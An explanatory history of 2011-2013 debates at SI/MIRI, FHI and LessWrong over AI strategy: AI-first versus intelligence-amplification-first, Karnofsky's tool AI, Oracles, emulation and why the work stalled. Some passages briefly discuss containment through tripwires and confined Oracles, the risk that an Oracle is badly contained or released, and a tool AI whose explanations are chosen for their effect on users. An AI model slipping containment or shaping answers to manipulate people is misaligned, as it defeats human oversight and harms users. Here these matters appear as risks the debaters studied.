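# Can a rationalist community produce strategy for advanced AI, and what would count as progress?

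## What was a "Singularity strategy", and who was meant to produce one?

A Singularity strategy is a reasoned choice of what to do before machines surpass humans in general intelligence, so that the arrival of such machines goes well for humanity. The phrase comes from a small circle of researchers, donors and forum writers who used it around 2011 and 2012. Most of them had ties to the Singularity Institute (SI) in California, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, or LessWrong, a website about reasoning better. Not everyone used the label. When Luke Muehlhauser, by then SI's executive director, began the series of posts *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), one reader asked whether to call the subject "AI safety strategies" or "Singularity strategies", and preferred the second. People now mostly call it AI strategy.

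This circle usually used "the Singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly quickly, to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity. The mechanism is a feedback loop. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that does it better than people can design a better machine, which can design a still better one. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965.

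The group used "Friendly AI" to mean a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. An unfriendly AI is one whose goals are not, whether it is hostile or merely indifferent. The group expected superintelligent AI to be unfriendly by default. Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* (2011) includes a short version of the argument by Daniel Dewey, whom FHI hired around that time. Dewey argues that human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI is unlikely to share them unless somebody puts significant effort into engineering them in.

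AI was only one possible route to greater intelligence. Intelligence amplification means making people smarter, for example through embryo selection or drugs. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, means copying a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Both matter because either might come before superintelligent AI, and a world with much smarter or uploaded humans might handle AI better or worse than ours.

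### The people and their money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher with no formal education after high school, founded SI in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first stated mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. By the time of the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) the mission had become broader: to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. (Older texts abbreviate the full name, Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to SIAI. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

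It was a small operation. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff in February 2011 and recorded spending of around $500,000 a year (Karnofsky, 2011). Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Anna Salamon, a full-time researcher, $36,000. Some junior people got room, board and $1,500 a month.

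The same notes list what each person was working on. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research literatures, such as the one on nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into books. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas published in academia, and a few visiting fellows worked on the theory of Friendly AI and on why we see no aliens. Nobody was listed as responsible for choosing between the different ways of making the Singularity go well, although Shulman and Salamon did write about such choices. In a sense, SI had already chosen. Its staff told Karnofsky that their mission was ultimately to see Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI, so the plan of August 2011 put open problems in Friendly AI theory first. Estimating the level of risk and modelling the paths to an intelligence explosion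 came last among the tasks under that heading.

FHI was a more academic affair. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it up at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, to study what its members called big-picture questions for human civilisation. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls an early staff of three salaried researchers besides the director, and £1.3 million from the school of the philanthropist James Martin between 2006 and 2012. Its first large subject was the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008 it also published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. AI took over later, and partly by accident. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, and the chapter on AI got out of hand. It grew into *Superintelligence*, which he published in 2014. FHI held its first conference explicitly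 about AI in January 2011, and hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. (The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after what its parting statement, as Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, called "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's philosophy faculty.)

Kaj Sotala (2011), in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, compared SI and FHI to decide which deserved his donations. SI took in $628,000 in 2009, and FHI's funding for the year to October 2009 was about $711,000, so together they had about $1.3 million a year. For 2008-2010, FHI had 22 selected journal articles and 34 book chapters. SI had 15 papers, nearly all uncited, plus about a million words of essays by Yudkowsky, which Sotala thought might well matter more than everything else on both lists. He found FHI's record more impressive but noted that FHI was less focused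 on AI. A researcher close to FHI gave a similar picture a few months later in a comment on *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He wrote that his colleagues counted AI among the top risks, alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but didn't think it dwarfed the others. From memory, he put their combined estimate of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%.

Most of the public argument took place on LessWrong. The site grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality that FHI started in November 2006 and where Yudkowsky wrote many of his essays. He opened LessWrong as a separate site in February 2009. By August 2011 it had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local chapters in more than 20 places, and the Singularity Institute described the surrounding community as a critical source of its funding and talent. The Institute also hoped to use the site for research, and there was a precedent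 for this. In 2009 Yudkowsky had posted some problems in decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well, and the discussion led to a workshop and then to a mailing list where the work continued.

### What makes a question strategic

In *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser sorted the open problems into safe AI architectures, safe AI goals, and strategy. The first two groups are technical. For example, suppose an AI's goal refers to objects in its model of the world, and the AI later replaces this model with a better one that doesn't contain those objects. What should the goal now refer to? An answer would be a piece of mathematics or a design, and it would hold regardless of who found it or how they meant to use it.

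Strategic questions are about what should be done, by whom and in what order. For whole brain emulation, how to scan a brain finely enough is a technical question, and whether emulations will arrive before human-level AI is a forecasting question. Whether anyone should try to speed emulation up is a strategic question. Muehlhauser left it open because uploaded researchers might solve the problem of Friendly AI, but the research might first produce a dangerous AI that imitates the brain without copying any particular person.

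A forecast informs that decision but does not settle it. Someone could know the exact year in which each technology will arrive if everybody carries on as now, and still not know what would happen if a few people worked to advance one of them. To decide, the group has to compare the futures that would follow from each of its options and judge how good each would be. Muehlhauser therefore classed forecasting under strategy, as an input. He wrote that there was no proven method for long-term technological forecasting, including expert surveys and prediction markets.

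Another question on his list is whether the community should do research for the next ten years, or spend seven of them raising money and improving the general level of sanity, then hire more and better researchers for the remaining three. Others are which problems humans must solve and which they can leave to an AI. There is also a question about what to publish, because most of the theory needed to build a safe architecture would, once finished, bring unfriendly AI closer too. Nearly every technical result therefore requires a strategic decision first.

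Participants in a workshop after SI's 2011 conference added more questions, which Muehlhauser reprinted in *AI Risk and Opportunity*. Some were broad, such as how hard it is to create Friendly AI, and others were oddly specific, such as whether the research could be done on a seastead (a floating settlement at sea) or whether environmentalists could be converted to the cause. Participants also asked how valuable strategy work is compared with doing the work directly.

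One obvious way to put off these decisions is to gather resources first, although someone must eventually decide how to use them. *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012), another LessWrong post from this period, calls such gathering "meta-work", which includes earning money, building the community and improving oneself. Meta-work is useful whichever plan turns out to be right. But the post warns that, judging by experience around SI, people who do only meta-work for a while have a good chance of never doing anything else. It advises them to also give a small sum, such as $15 a month, to strategy or direct work.

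### Nudging the future

In July 2011, Wei Dai, a computer scientist and LessWrong regular, tried to reduce the subject to one question: "In what direction should we nudge the future" to make a positive Singularity as likely and as beneficial as possible? "We" meant the people around SI, FHI and LessWrong. Dai was surprised that they had discussed this so little, since both the Singularity and "being strategic" were popular topics on the site.

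Dai had considered two other ways of asking the question. One was "What quest should we embark upon to save the world?", which Dai took to be Yudkowsky's instinctive version. Dai worried that the word "quest" appeals to a part of the brain built mainly for signalling (showing other people what sort of person one is), when the task calls for planning. Thinking this way can make a project look like the right answer because it is heroic.

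The other candidate was to ask which strategy maximises expected utility. This is the textbook rule for choosing under uncertainty. For each available action $a$, list the possible outcomes $o$, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability given that action, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Dai did not dispute the rule, but objected that it is too technical for people to grasp intuitively and that nobody had the tools to fill in the numbers. Much of the uncertainty is logical or philosophical. In Dai's example, if building a Friendly AI from scratch takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, then pushing for it straight away is pointless. Whether it does take that is a fact about mathematics and philosophy that no one can look up or sample. Standard probability theory is little help, because it assumes that reasoners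 already see every logical consequence of what they know.

The "nudge" question keeps the formula's structure but uses ordinary words, with the chances of a positive Singularity in place of the probabilities and its impact in place of the values. "Nudge" also suits a group with a little over a million dollars a year between its two institutes, which could hope to influence events but hardly to control them. However, answering the question depends mostly on intuition. Dai thought that people could train their intuitions somewhat, by studying the history of AI and philosophy or by practising to counter known biases, but doubted that this would resolve the differences between people's intuitions.

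The question also assumes that a Singularity is worth having. Dai argued that humanity will eventually want at least one Friendly superintelligence, because otherwise an unfriendly one will probably arise or civilisation will collapse. A world with nothing smarter than present-day humans did not seem to him stable over billions of years. One commenter questioned the assumption, suggesting that if the aim is to cure ageing and end scarcity, people with enhanced intelligence might manage that without superintelligent AI, at least for a good while, leaving time to develop AI slowly. Muehlhauser still opened his 2012 series with Dai's wording, changing "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion".

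These people should have been better placed than anyone to answer. As Muehlhauser pointed out there, nobody can try several intelligence explosions and keep the one that works best, so people have to get the thinking right in advance, without the feedback that corrects mistakes in ordinary science. Reasoning well without feedback was more or less what LessWrong was for. SI made a similar claim for itself. Its staff told Karnofsky that one purpose of Vassar's panel of experts was to demonstrate that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world". Karnofsky answered that people with this skill ought to be able to turn it into achievements that would impress outsiders, and that he had seen few so far.

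In late August 2012 Dai raised much the same doubt from the inside. Someone close to SI had told Dai that various people there had worked on Singularity strategy but had produced only disorganised, unpublishable writings, which others had tried and failed to organise. People on LessWrong argued in all directions with little sense of progress. Dai asked why neither SI nor LessWrong had attracted or produced any good strategists, when strategic thinking must surely be a core part of rationality: "Why are we so bad at this?"

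## What did the early strategists disagree about?

Much of the arguing Dai complained about was over what to attempt first. The "AI first" camp wanted researchers to start on Friendly AI directly. The "IA first" camp, named for intelligence amplification (or enhancement), wanted to make some people much more intelligent and leave Friendly AI to them. Both camps thought that careless development would produce an unfriendly AI. They disagreed about how hard each technology was, and so about which could arrive in time.

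### Yudkowsky's case for AI first

In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued for developing AI first. He sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate. A local plan needs only a small group with enough money, a majoritarian plan needs most people to go along, and a unanimous plan needs everybody. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but vastly easier than changing world politics. Speeding up a technology is a local plan, while slowing it down takes a majority and stopping it altogether tends to take everybody.

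Yudkowsky also expected sharp jumps in AI's intelligence, a claim he debated at length with the economist Robin Hanson. If such jumps happen, the future depends mainly on whichever AI first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. Somebody then has to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. But they only have to do it once, so a small group could in principle manage it.

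Another question was whether enhanced humans could do the job instead. Yudkowsky considered an extreme version, in which researchers upload people and slowly upgrade them until they are superintelligent. He argued that anyone able to do this could very probably have built an AI already, and compared the project to enlarging a bird until it is the size of a 747, when building a 747 would be easier. Running an upload takes far more computing power than the brain contains. By the time scanners are good enough to make one, neuroscientists will have spent years looking at detailed pictures of working neural circuits. Upgrading the scanned mind also requires understanding how those circuits produce intelligence.

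He doubted that milder enhancement would help much. A drug that raises an average person's IQ to 140 produces nobody smarter than the smartest people alive, and an institute could hire one of them instead. Stronger enhancement might drive people insane, because the brain evolved to work within narrow limits, and an insane genius might build a dangerous AI. Biological enhancement would also be slow. Regulators might refuse to approve the experiments, and even geniuses need years to learn their subject.

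His main argument was about what would happen if he was wrong. If AI turned out to be far harder than enhancement, the enhanced humans would arrive first and the early work on Friendly AI would have done no harm, but if AI turned out to be easier, "the wait could be fatal". He thought deliberately not working on Friendly AI would help in only a small range of possible worlds, and would be irrelevant or harmful in a large range.

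Yudkowsky was not very confident in this view. In the chapter, he says that he might switch jobs if someone found an enhancement technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter. In 2002 he had written that he would like to see research organisations pursue enhancement, and had offered them his ideas. A reader quoted this in a comment on his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Yudkowsky had by then realised that Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he once thought, and the reader asked whether he had reconsidered if AI was still the best route.

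### Dai's case for smarter people first

In his July 2011 post on where to "nudge" the future, Dai argued that a team below some level of intelligence has practically no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seem at best just barely smart enough to build a superintelligent unfriendly AI. A Friendly AI is at least as hard to build, and it would be surprising if both required exactly the same level of intelligence. So present-day humans may well be able to build an unfriendly AI but not a Friendly one.

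People in that gap can do harm by trying. Dai suggested that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident first rises and then falls with the builders' intelligence, because dull builders produce nothing that works and brilliant ones presumably notice what could go wrong. He felt that current humans had a low chance of success even with unlimited money, and a high chance of building an unfriendly AI or helping someone else build one.

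He therefore wanted to raise the number of geniuses, meaning people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with IQs of 180 or more. Possible methods were cloning and embryo selection, in which doctors create several embryos and implant the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. Meanwhile, the community would try to delay all significant AI work until the children had grown up and could do the research. Even if this went wrong, the resulting future would probably still reflect human values to some degree. Dai acknowledged in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already described enhancement as a route to the Singularity in 1993, and that Carl Shulman had discussed repeated embryo selection in 2009.

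In the comments Dai turned to Yudkowsky's claim that early work on Friendly AI does no harm. Suppose that unfriendly AI and enhancement are about equally hard, and Friendly AI is much harder. An attempt at Friendly AI then takes people and money away from enhancement and makes it more likely that unfriendly AI comes first. Dai listed several ways in which this could happen:

- The attempt gives competitive people a reason to start AI projects of their own.
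- Unless security is nearly perfect, ideas and code leak to builders who care less about safety.
- The team may build an unfriendly AI by accident.
- It is hard to campaign against AI while building one.

Dai also argued about the order in which the technologies were likely to arrive. Friendly AI cannot be easier to build than unfriendly AI, so its builders always start at a disadvantage. The difficulty of enhancement isn't tied to the difficulty of AI in this way, so enhancement could turn out to be the easiest of the three. This is correct, but it shows only that enhancement could arrive first. How likely that was depends on how many decades each technology needs, and Dai had no better information about that than Yudkowsky did.

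### Would smarter people be safer?

Several commenters disputed the premise that humans are only barely smart enough. One pointed out that people had worked out probability theory within the last 500 years, utility theory within the last 100 and a formal theory of causality within the last 50, and argued that at that rate another 500 years would surely be enough to build general AI. Dai answered that only the next 100 years mattered, because enhancement or emulation would probably arrive by then anyway. The commenter accepted this. Another commenter objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how the species that invented windmills went on to invent space shuttles. Dai replied that shuttles need higher mathematics, which people below a certain IQ cannot learn at all.

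A more practical objection was that if humans are already smart enough to build unfriendly AI, economic and political pressure will make somebody do it within a few decades, before a generation of geniuses could grow up. The geniuses might also give in to the same pressure. Dai answered that Friendly AI would probably be too slow as well. He argued that smarter people would be less tempted to cut corners, because the safe version would look only a little harder to them than the dangerous one. They would also see the danger more clearly. When someone asked for evidence that even a von Neumann could build a Friendly AI, Dai said that people that clever would notice if they couldn't, and would look for a less direct route.

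This last answer assumes that intelligence brings good judgement about AI, which there are reasons to doubt. In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could probably work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and were not in a race. He thought that if they failed, it would be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves with IQ above about 140. Enhancement would also speed up science and the economy, and he leaned towards thinking that slower growth gives Friendly AI a better chance.

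The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes put it more bluntly in a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Most of the world's existing geniuses do not work on Friendly AI, and he thought they had done more to advance the unfriendly kind. He expected extra geniuses to speed up everything at once, so that humanity would reach the same place sooner. The objection is strong because it rests on how clever people actually behave, while Dai was only guessing how cleverer people would. But it applies to a general increase in the number of geniuses, and is weaker if a project can select for judgement as well as intelligence, though Byrnes noted that the science for that does not exist yet.

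### An example with invented numbers

The structure of the dispute is simple enough to write down. Let $s$ be the chance that direct work on Friendly AI succeeds. Let $q$ be the chance that nobody builds an unfriendly AI before the enhanced humans are ready, and $w$ the chance that those humans then succeed. Waiting only works if both of these go well, so it is the better plan when

$$q \times w > s, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{s}{w}.$$

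The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose direct work has a 10% chance of success ($s = 0.10$) and enhanced humans would have a 50% chance ($w = 0.5$). Waiting is then the better choice if $q$ is above 0.20. Someone who puts $q$ at 0.15 should start on Friendly AI now, because waiting has only a 7.5% chance of success, while someone who puts it at 0.25 should wait, because that chance rises to 12.5%.

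Nobody could estimate $q$ that well. An embryo selected in 2011 would not become a working researcher until the late 2030s, so $q$ depends on when unfriendly AI would otherwise arrive, how soon embryo selection works, and whether anyone can slow AI down in the meantime. A reasonable person could have said 0.05 or 0.6. The threshold also moves with the other two guesses:

| Direct work succeeds ($s$) | Enhanced humans succeed ($w$) | Waiting is better if $q$ exceeds |
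|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

The second row is closer to Dai's view, since he thought direct work was nearly hopeless. The third row fits someone who doubts that a higher IQ would help much.

The formula treats the two plans as exclusive, and Yudkowsky could object that they aren't. People can work on Friendly AI now, and if they fail, enhanced humans may still get their turn. If $q'$ is the chance that this second opportunity survives a failed first attempt, the combined chance of success is $s + (1-s)\,q'w$. With $q = 0.30$ and $w = 0.5$, waiting alone gives a 15% chance of success. If $s$ is 0.10, the early attempt is worth making unless it lowers the chance of a second opportunity from 0.30 to about 0.11 or less. If $s$ is only 0.01, a drop to 0.28 is enough to make the attempt harmful. So how much leakage and accidental help to rivals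 one can tolerate depends on how likely the direct attempt is to succeed, which they already disagreed about.

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong regular who favoured open research on Friendly AI, told Dai from memory that he thought the risk of never solving the problem was something like 95% if people worked on it before emulation arrived, and 97% if they didn't. He granted that the research might raise the danger in any given period of years. Dai objected that Nesov's reasoning focused on one unlikely way of winning and neglected how open research would affect the others. Nesov thought the others were nearly hopeless too, so his case for the research depended on the two-percentage-point difference between his rough estimates.

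Dai's side did not clearly lose the argument. In 2011 Justin Shovelain had privately circulated a draft arguing for IA first, and he told Dai that most of its two dozen or so readers agreed or nearly agreed with it. The proposal then faded. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's insistence on building Friendly AI directly contributed to this, but says he has no direct evidence. Another commenter in the 2025 discussion offered a more mundane explanation, which was that people he talked to had assumed MIRI was already working on enhancement.

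### Karnofsky's third option

Both camps pictured the eventual AI as an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the AI need not be an agent. GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate SI, and he explained why GiveWell would not recommend a donation.

Karnofsky's first objection was to building a Friendly AI at all. Even if SI finished its design, believed its safety argument was airtight, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it, he put the probability of a disaster above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, or the formal definition of "safe" might leave something out. The AI's model of the world might be wrong in a way that shows only after it has begun to change things. He quoted Dai's point that cryptographers still make such errors after decades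 of practice at proving their systems secure. The plan also allowed no tests along the way, and complex plans usually fail without them.

His alternative was "tool AI", and his example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the user the best one, and leaves the user to decide whether to drive it. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given its data, and then displays the answer with an explanation. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can leave the acting out. Such a system would have no motive to deceive anyone, and people could use it to work out how to build a safe agent, with experiments at each stage. The tool might help so much that all earlier theory about Friendly AI became pointless.

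Karnofsky also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, since future AI would probably look nothing like SI's picture of it. He had tried out some of these ideas in 2011 on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported SI. In the transcript published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn hoped for practical safety devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down when it misbehaves, but admitted that nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his problem with the work. He concluded in 2012 that SI would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the risk, because it encouraged people to build agents.

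He was just as critical of the organisation. He cited the theft of $118,803 from it in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, and repeated his 2011 complaint about its lack of impressive achievements.

Muehlhauser read a draft and largely accepted the criticisms of the organisation. In a comment that Karnofsky printed at the top, he said the complaints were either correct, especially those about SI's past competence, or incorrect in ways that SI had never clearly explained in writing. The complaint about tool AI belonged to the latter group. He later maintained that the first objection depended on the second. This seems right, because a 90% chance of disaster is a reason to drop a plan only if another plan has better odds.

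Much therefore depended on whether tools really are safer. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that they only sound safer when described in English. A general-purpose planning tool has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of possible actions, search through far more plans than it could examine one by one, and explain the result. Nobody knew how to build any of these parts safely. The explanation alone is a serious problem, because if the tool reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, no human can check the claim by reading the calculation.

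The tool could be made to choose explanations that people can follow, but it would then be choosing what to tell people according to the effect on them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will soon die of it whatever he does. The patient kills himself, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was accurate. To rule out cases like this, somebody has to specify what a good outcome is, which Friendly AI researchers were already trying to do. Yudkowsky thought a safe tool would need much the same team as a safe agent.

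He also denied that SI had been negligent in not discussing the idea, since leading AI researchers had proposed many supposedly obvious solutions and tool AI was not among them. Most software is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. As for the 90%, he asked how anyone could know in advance that 100 brilliant people would miss something, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

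Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise in the comments, using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Programmers could have AIXI compute and print the best policy, study its likely effects, adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, and only then act on it. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only aim at patterns in its own sensory data. Nobody knew how to make it aim at something in the outside world, even in a toy universe where the goal was just to produce a certain moving shape.

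Yudkowsky made the stronger technical argument, showing that "just display the plan" leaves most of the difficulty unsolved. He did not show that tools are as dangerous as agents, and he acknowledged that a tool might still be the best design. The systems companies later built fit neither picture very well. The first large language models mostly answered questions and were useful for a very wide range of tasks without taking actions, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected. Developers then turned them into agents because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. Yudkowsky had given the same reason when he wrote about cars and trading programs.

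### Oracles, emulation and delay

Some less central participants in these debates wanted to pursue several approaches. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the researcher close to FHI who had supplied its rough estimate of AI risk said he didn't expect anyone to finish a Friendly AI in time. He wanted to steer projects that would otherwise produce unfriendly AI towards an "Oracle", a confined system that only answers questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, an Oracle might have goals of its own, so its builders would have to contain it. It would still allow experiments, and it might persuade people that superintelligence was possible while they were alive to do something about it. Dai replied that an Oracle is much easier to turn into an unfriendly AI than into a Friendly one, and that once the knowledge spread, someone would contain their Oracle badly or release it on purpose. Another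 commenter worried that safety guidelines for Oracles would make AI researchers think the problem was solved.

The same researcher recommended pushing for whole brain emulation, and wanted the scanning technology to come first so that the result would be copies of actual people and not a brain-like AI. Supporters of emulation disagreed about whether to hurry it. One participant wanted it to come late, when computers would be fast enough to run uploaded researchers at high speed and give them a head start. On that view, funding emulation in 2012 might do harm.

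Dai's own plan included delaying AI, because embryo selection takes decades. He suggested to the FHI researcher that the right message for AI projects might be that they shouldn't build general AI at all. Yudkowsky had already given the standard reply in his chapter, that slowing a technology down requires a political movement and years of work by many people. In 2012 the community had too few people and too little influence for that, so it could only choose what its own members worked on.

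## Why did the early discussion stall?

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, answered Dai's question in the comments and accepted much of the complaint. He agreed that Singularity strategy was "bogged down" but expected this to change, because FHI had decided to spend a few years on the subject while Bostrom wrote his book, and the institute was taking on part-time researchers. Muehlhauser and Dai argued about the causes of the stall in those comments, and again at greater length in September 2013.

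A discussion can stall because its participants finish very little work, or because they keep disagreeing however much they finish. A staff shortage would explain low output, which hiring should fix, but not why people who had read the same arguments drew different conclusions. The year 2013 offers a rough test of the staffing explanation, because the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, had one of its missing strategists back and published a good deal.

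### Too few people and too little on paper

Muehlhauser first answered that SI was short of the time, money and people needed to turn its unpublished strategy work into prose. There was less of this work than Dai had heard, and it consisted of scribbled notes, half-finished models and "thoughts in brains". Most readers would also need the basics explained first, and hardly anybody had written those explanations. His own series of posts had stopped partly for this reason.

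Two of SI's most knowledgeable strategists had also become unavailable. Anna Salamon was launching the Center for Applied Rationality, which took over SI's courses in reasoning, and Carl Shulman was on a long unpaid leave. In such a small group, their absence could easily set progress back a year. But Dai had already complained about the lack of discussion in July 2011, when both still worked at SI. The staff had other priorities even then. MIRI's later account of its history describes its main focus from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning.

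Shulman came back, and under the plan MIRI (2013) published in April, he would spend nearly the whole year on strategy. Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on the economics of an intelligence explosion. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists results including four self-published papers, four papers aimed at journals, four book chapters (written earlier), 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. Staff also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book. A short post typically took 5 to 25 hours and a long one 10 to 60, so all 23 posts probably took less than half of one person's working year.

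The shortage of staff therefore explains the low output, and a fairly small effort relieved the shortage. But the extra work did not produce a strategy. Muehlhauser wrote in the same review that people had picked most of the "low-hanging fruit", and that this alone did not make it clear how to win.

In 2013 Muehlhauser told Dai that MIRI's strategy meetings quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for more than five years but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. Dai asked whether it wasn't crazy that humanity might go through the Singularity with only two or three people having thought hard about it. Muehlhauser agreed, and said he had tried many remedies. He said that paying the two of them more would not make them write faster, and that sending somebody to talk to them and write up notes mostly failed unless he did it himself, and he had an organisation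 to run. Writing up strategy also competed with other uses of their time, such as Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which was the most common answer when Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI.

Dai took this as a reason to stop waiting for the insiders. He argued that newcomers only had to catch up with what was public, and that MIRI was discouraging them by suggesting otherwise. He also doubted that unpublished reasoning was a good guide even for MIRI, because no outsider could check it. Muehlhauser thought that Dai could reinvent much of what the insiders knew, but that almost nobody else could.

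He did try lowering his standards. His 2013 post on intelligence amplification and Friendly AI was an experiment in publishing quick, rough thoughts. He soon concluded that the experiment had failed, though it consisted of only one post, which one reader called useful. When he and Dai were arguing about how MIRI would get everyone to stop if its research turned out to be dangerous, he passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss it in person. Dai was willing, but warned that Yudkowsky was much better than he was at arguing in real time. Another reader asked for a written summary, expecting that many people would want one.

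LessWrong went in circles because its users kept rediscovering arguments that others had already answered in private. But the private notes probably didn't contain a solution, since the people with access to them didn't entirely agree with each other. Muehlhauser himself doubted that Bostrom's book, after many person-years of work, would contain any strategic insight new to insiders.

### What people would not say in public

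Some of the silence was deliberate. In an earlier thread, Dai had urged Muehlhauser to explain SI's reasoning on LessWrong just as he would explain it to Bostrom. Muehlhauser said he would learn more from an hour with Bostrom and an hour with the theoretical computer scientist Paul Christiano than from four hours of writing for passers-by. He also feared that readers without the background would think he sounded crazy.

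Salamon then admitted that she too had made excuses, saying that public discussion would take too long or that nobody would feel they were making progress. She actually wanted to "avoid alienating people" and to avoid starting conflicts whose outcomes she couldn't predict. She guessed that this was not a good enough reason to stay silent, but was unsure. One commenter immediately objected that readers would now imagine something horrible, which gave some support to her worry.

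People at SI also worried that some ideas would help others build a dangerous AI. Muehlhauser did not think this applied to most of the research. In a comment on his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he pointed out that SI would hardly be writing a public list of open problems in Friendly AI if most of the research were dangerous to share. But it was hard to tell which ideas were safe. Muehlhauser's *Strategic research on AI risk* (2012) proposes a study of which topics people should discuss in public, but lists it among the projects SI had no money for. In early 2013 MIRI was still deciding case by case, and Muehlhauser mentioned a meeting the following week about whether to publish one result.

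Secrecy reduced what outsiders could read and criticise, but it probably had little other effect. If it had been the main obstacle, the private discussion should have gone well. That discussion went further than the public one, but it left the same large questions open. Dai also published his strategic ideas freely and found them easy to write.

### Strategists or mathematicians?

Muehlhauser's more considered answer to Dai was that good strategists were hard to produce. They needed to know about technological forecasting, several kinds of AI research, economics, physics, the philosophy of science, theories of value and other subjects, and in 2012 no book brought these together. Good strategists were also hard to recognise, because a person had to read 500 pages and talk regularly with SI or FHI for months before anyone could tell whether they would be useful. If SI called publicly for strategists,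 Muehlhauser expected to be "inundated" with offers from people who had thought about the subject for a month and read fewer than 100 pages.

Mathematicians could prove themselves much faster, by making a useful comment on a written problem. SI therefore appealed for "hero mathematicians". Muehlhauser's *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012) explains that SI wanted them young because young people are more open to radical ideas, have less of a career to protect, and are better at inventing mathematics.

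Dai thought SI should give higher priority to recruiting and training "hero strategists". He objected to the claim in *So You Want to Save the World* that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers must save the world. Muehlhauser replied that he had counted strategists as philosophers, and that most of SI's and FHI's research so far had been strategic. He also hoped that some of the mathematicians would turn out to be good at strategy. Dai and Christiano were among the few people whose strategic writing he would make time for, and both came from mathematics and computer science.

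Another commenter suggested sending would-be strategists to LessWrong to prove themselves. This seems a better idea than it may have looked, because people knew Dai, who was not on SI's staff, as a strategist largely through his posts. Reading a few good posts would also have taken SI much less time than months of conversation.

MIRI's April 2013 plan made the mathematics of Friendly AI the priority and gave strategy a minority of the research budget. MIRI considered good strategic research valuable but "difficult to purchase", because few people could do it and others had little to read to catch up. Academics were also slow to take an interest in work that crossed several disciplines and rested on assumptions they might not share. A clearly stated mathematical problem had none of these drawbacks. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within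 hours. A workshop for a handful of mathematicians cost only about $5,000.

Dai doubted that the work was safe, and had explained one of his reasons in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). As he understood it, most people at SI thought that even if building a Friendly AI looked too risky at the time, that estimate might be wrong, so a team should investigate properly before anyone gave up. Dai accepted this, but pointed out that the investigators might be biased. They could overrate their own abilities, refuse to abandon years of work, or become attached to being Friendly AI researchers. If the team decided to give up, members who disagreed might leave and take dangerous knowledge to a project of their own.

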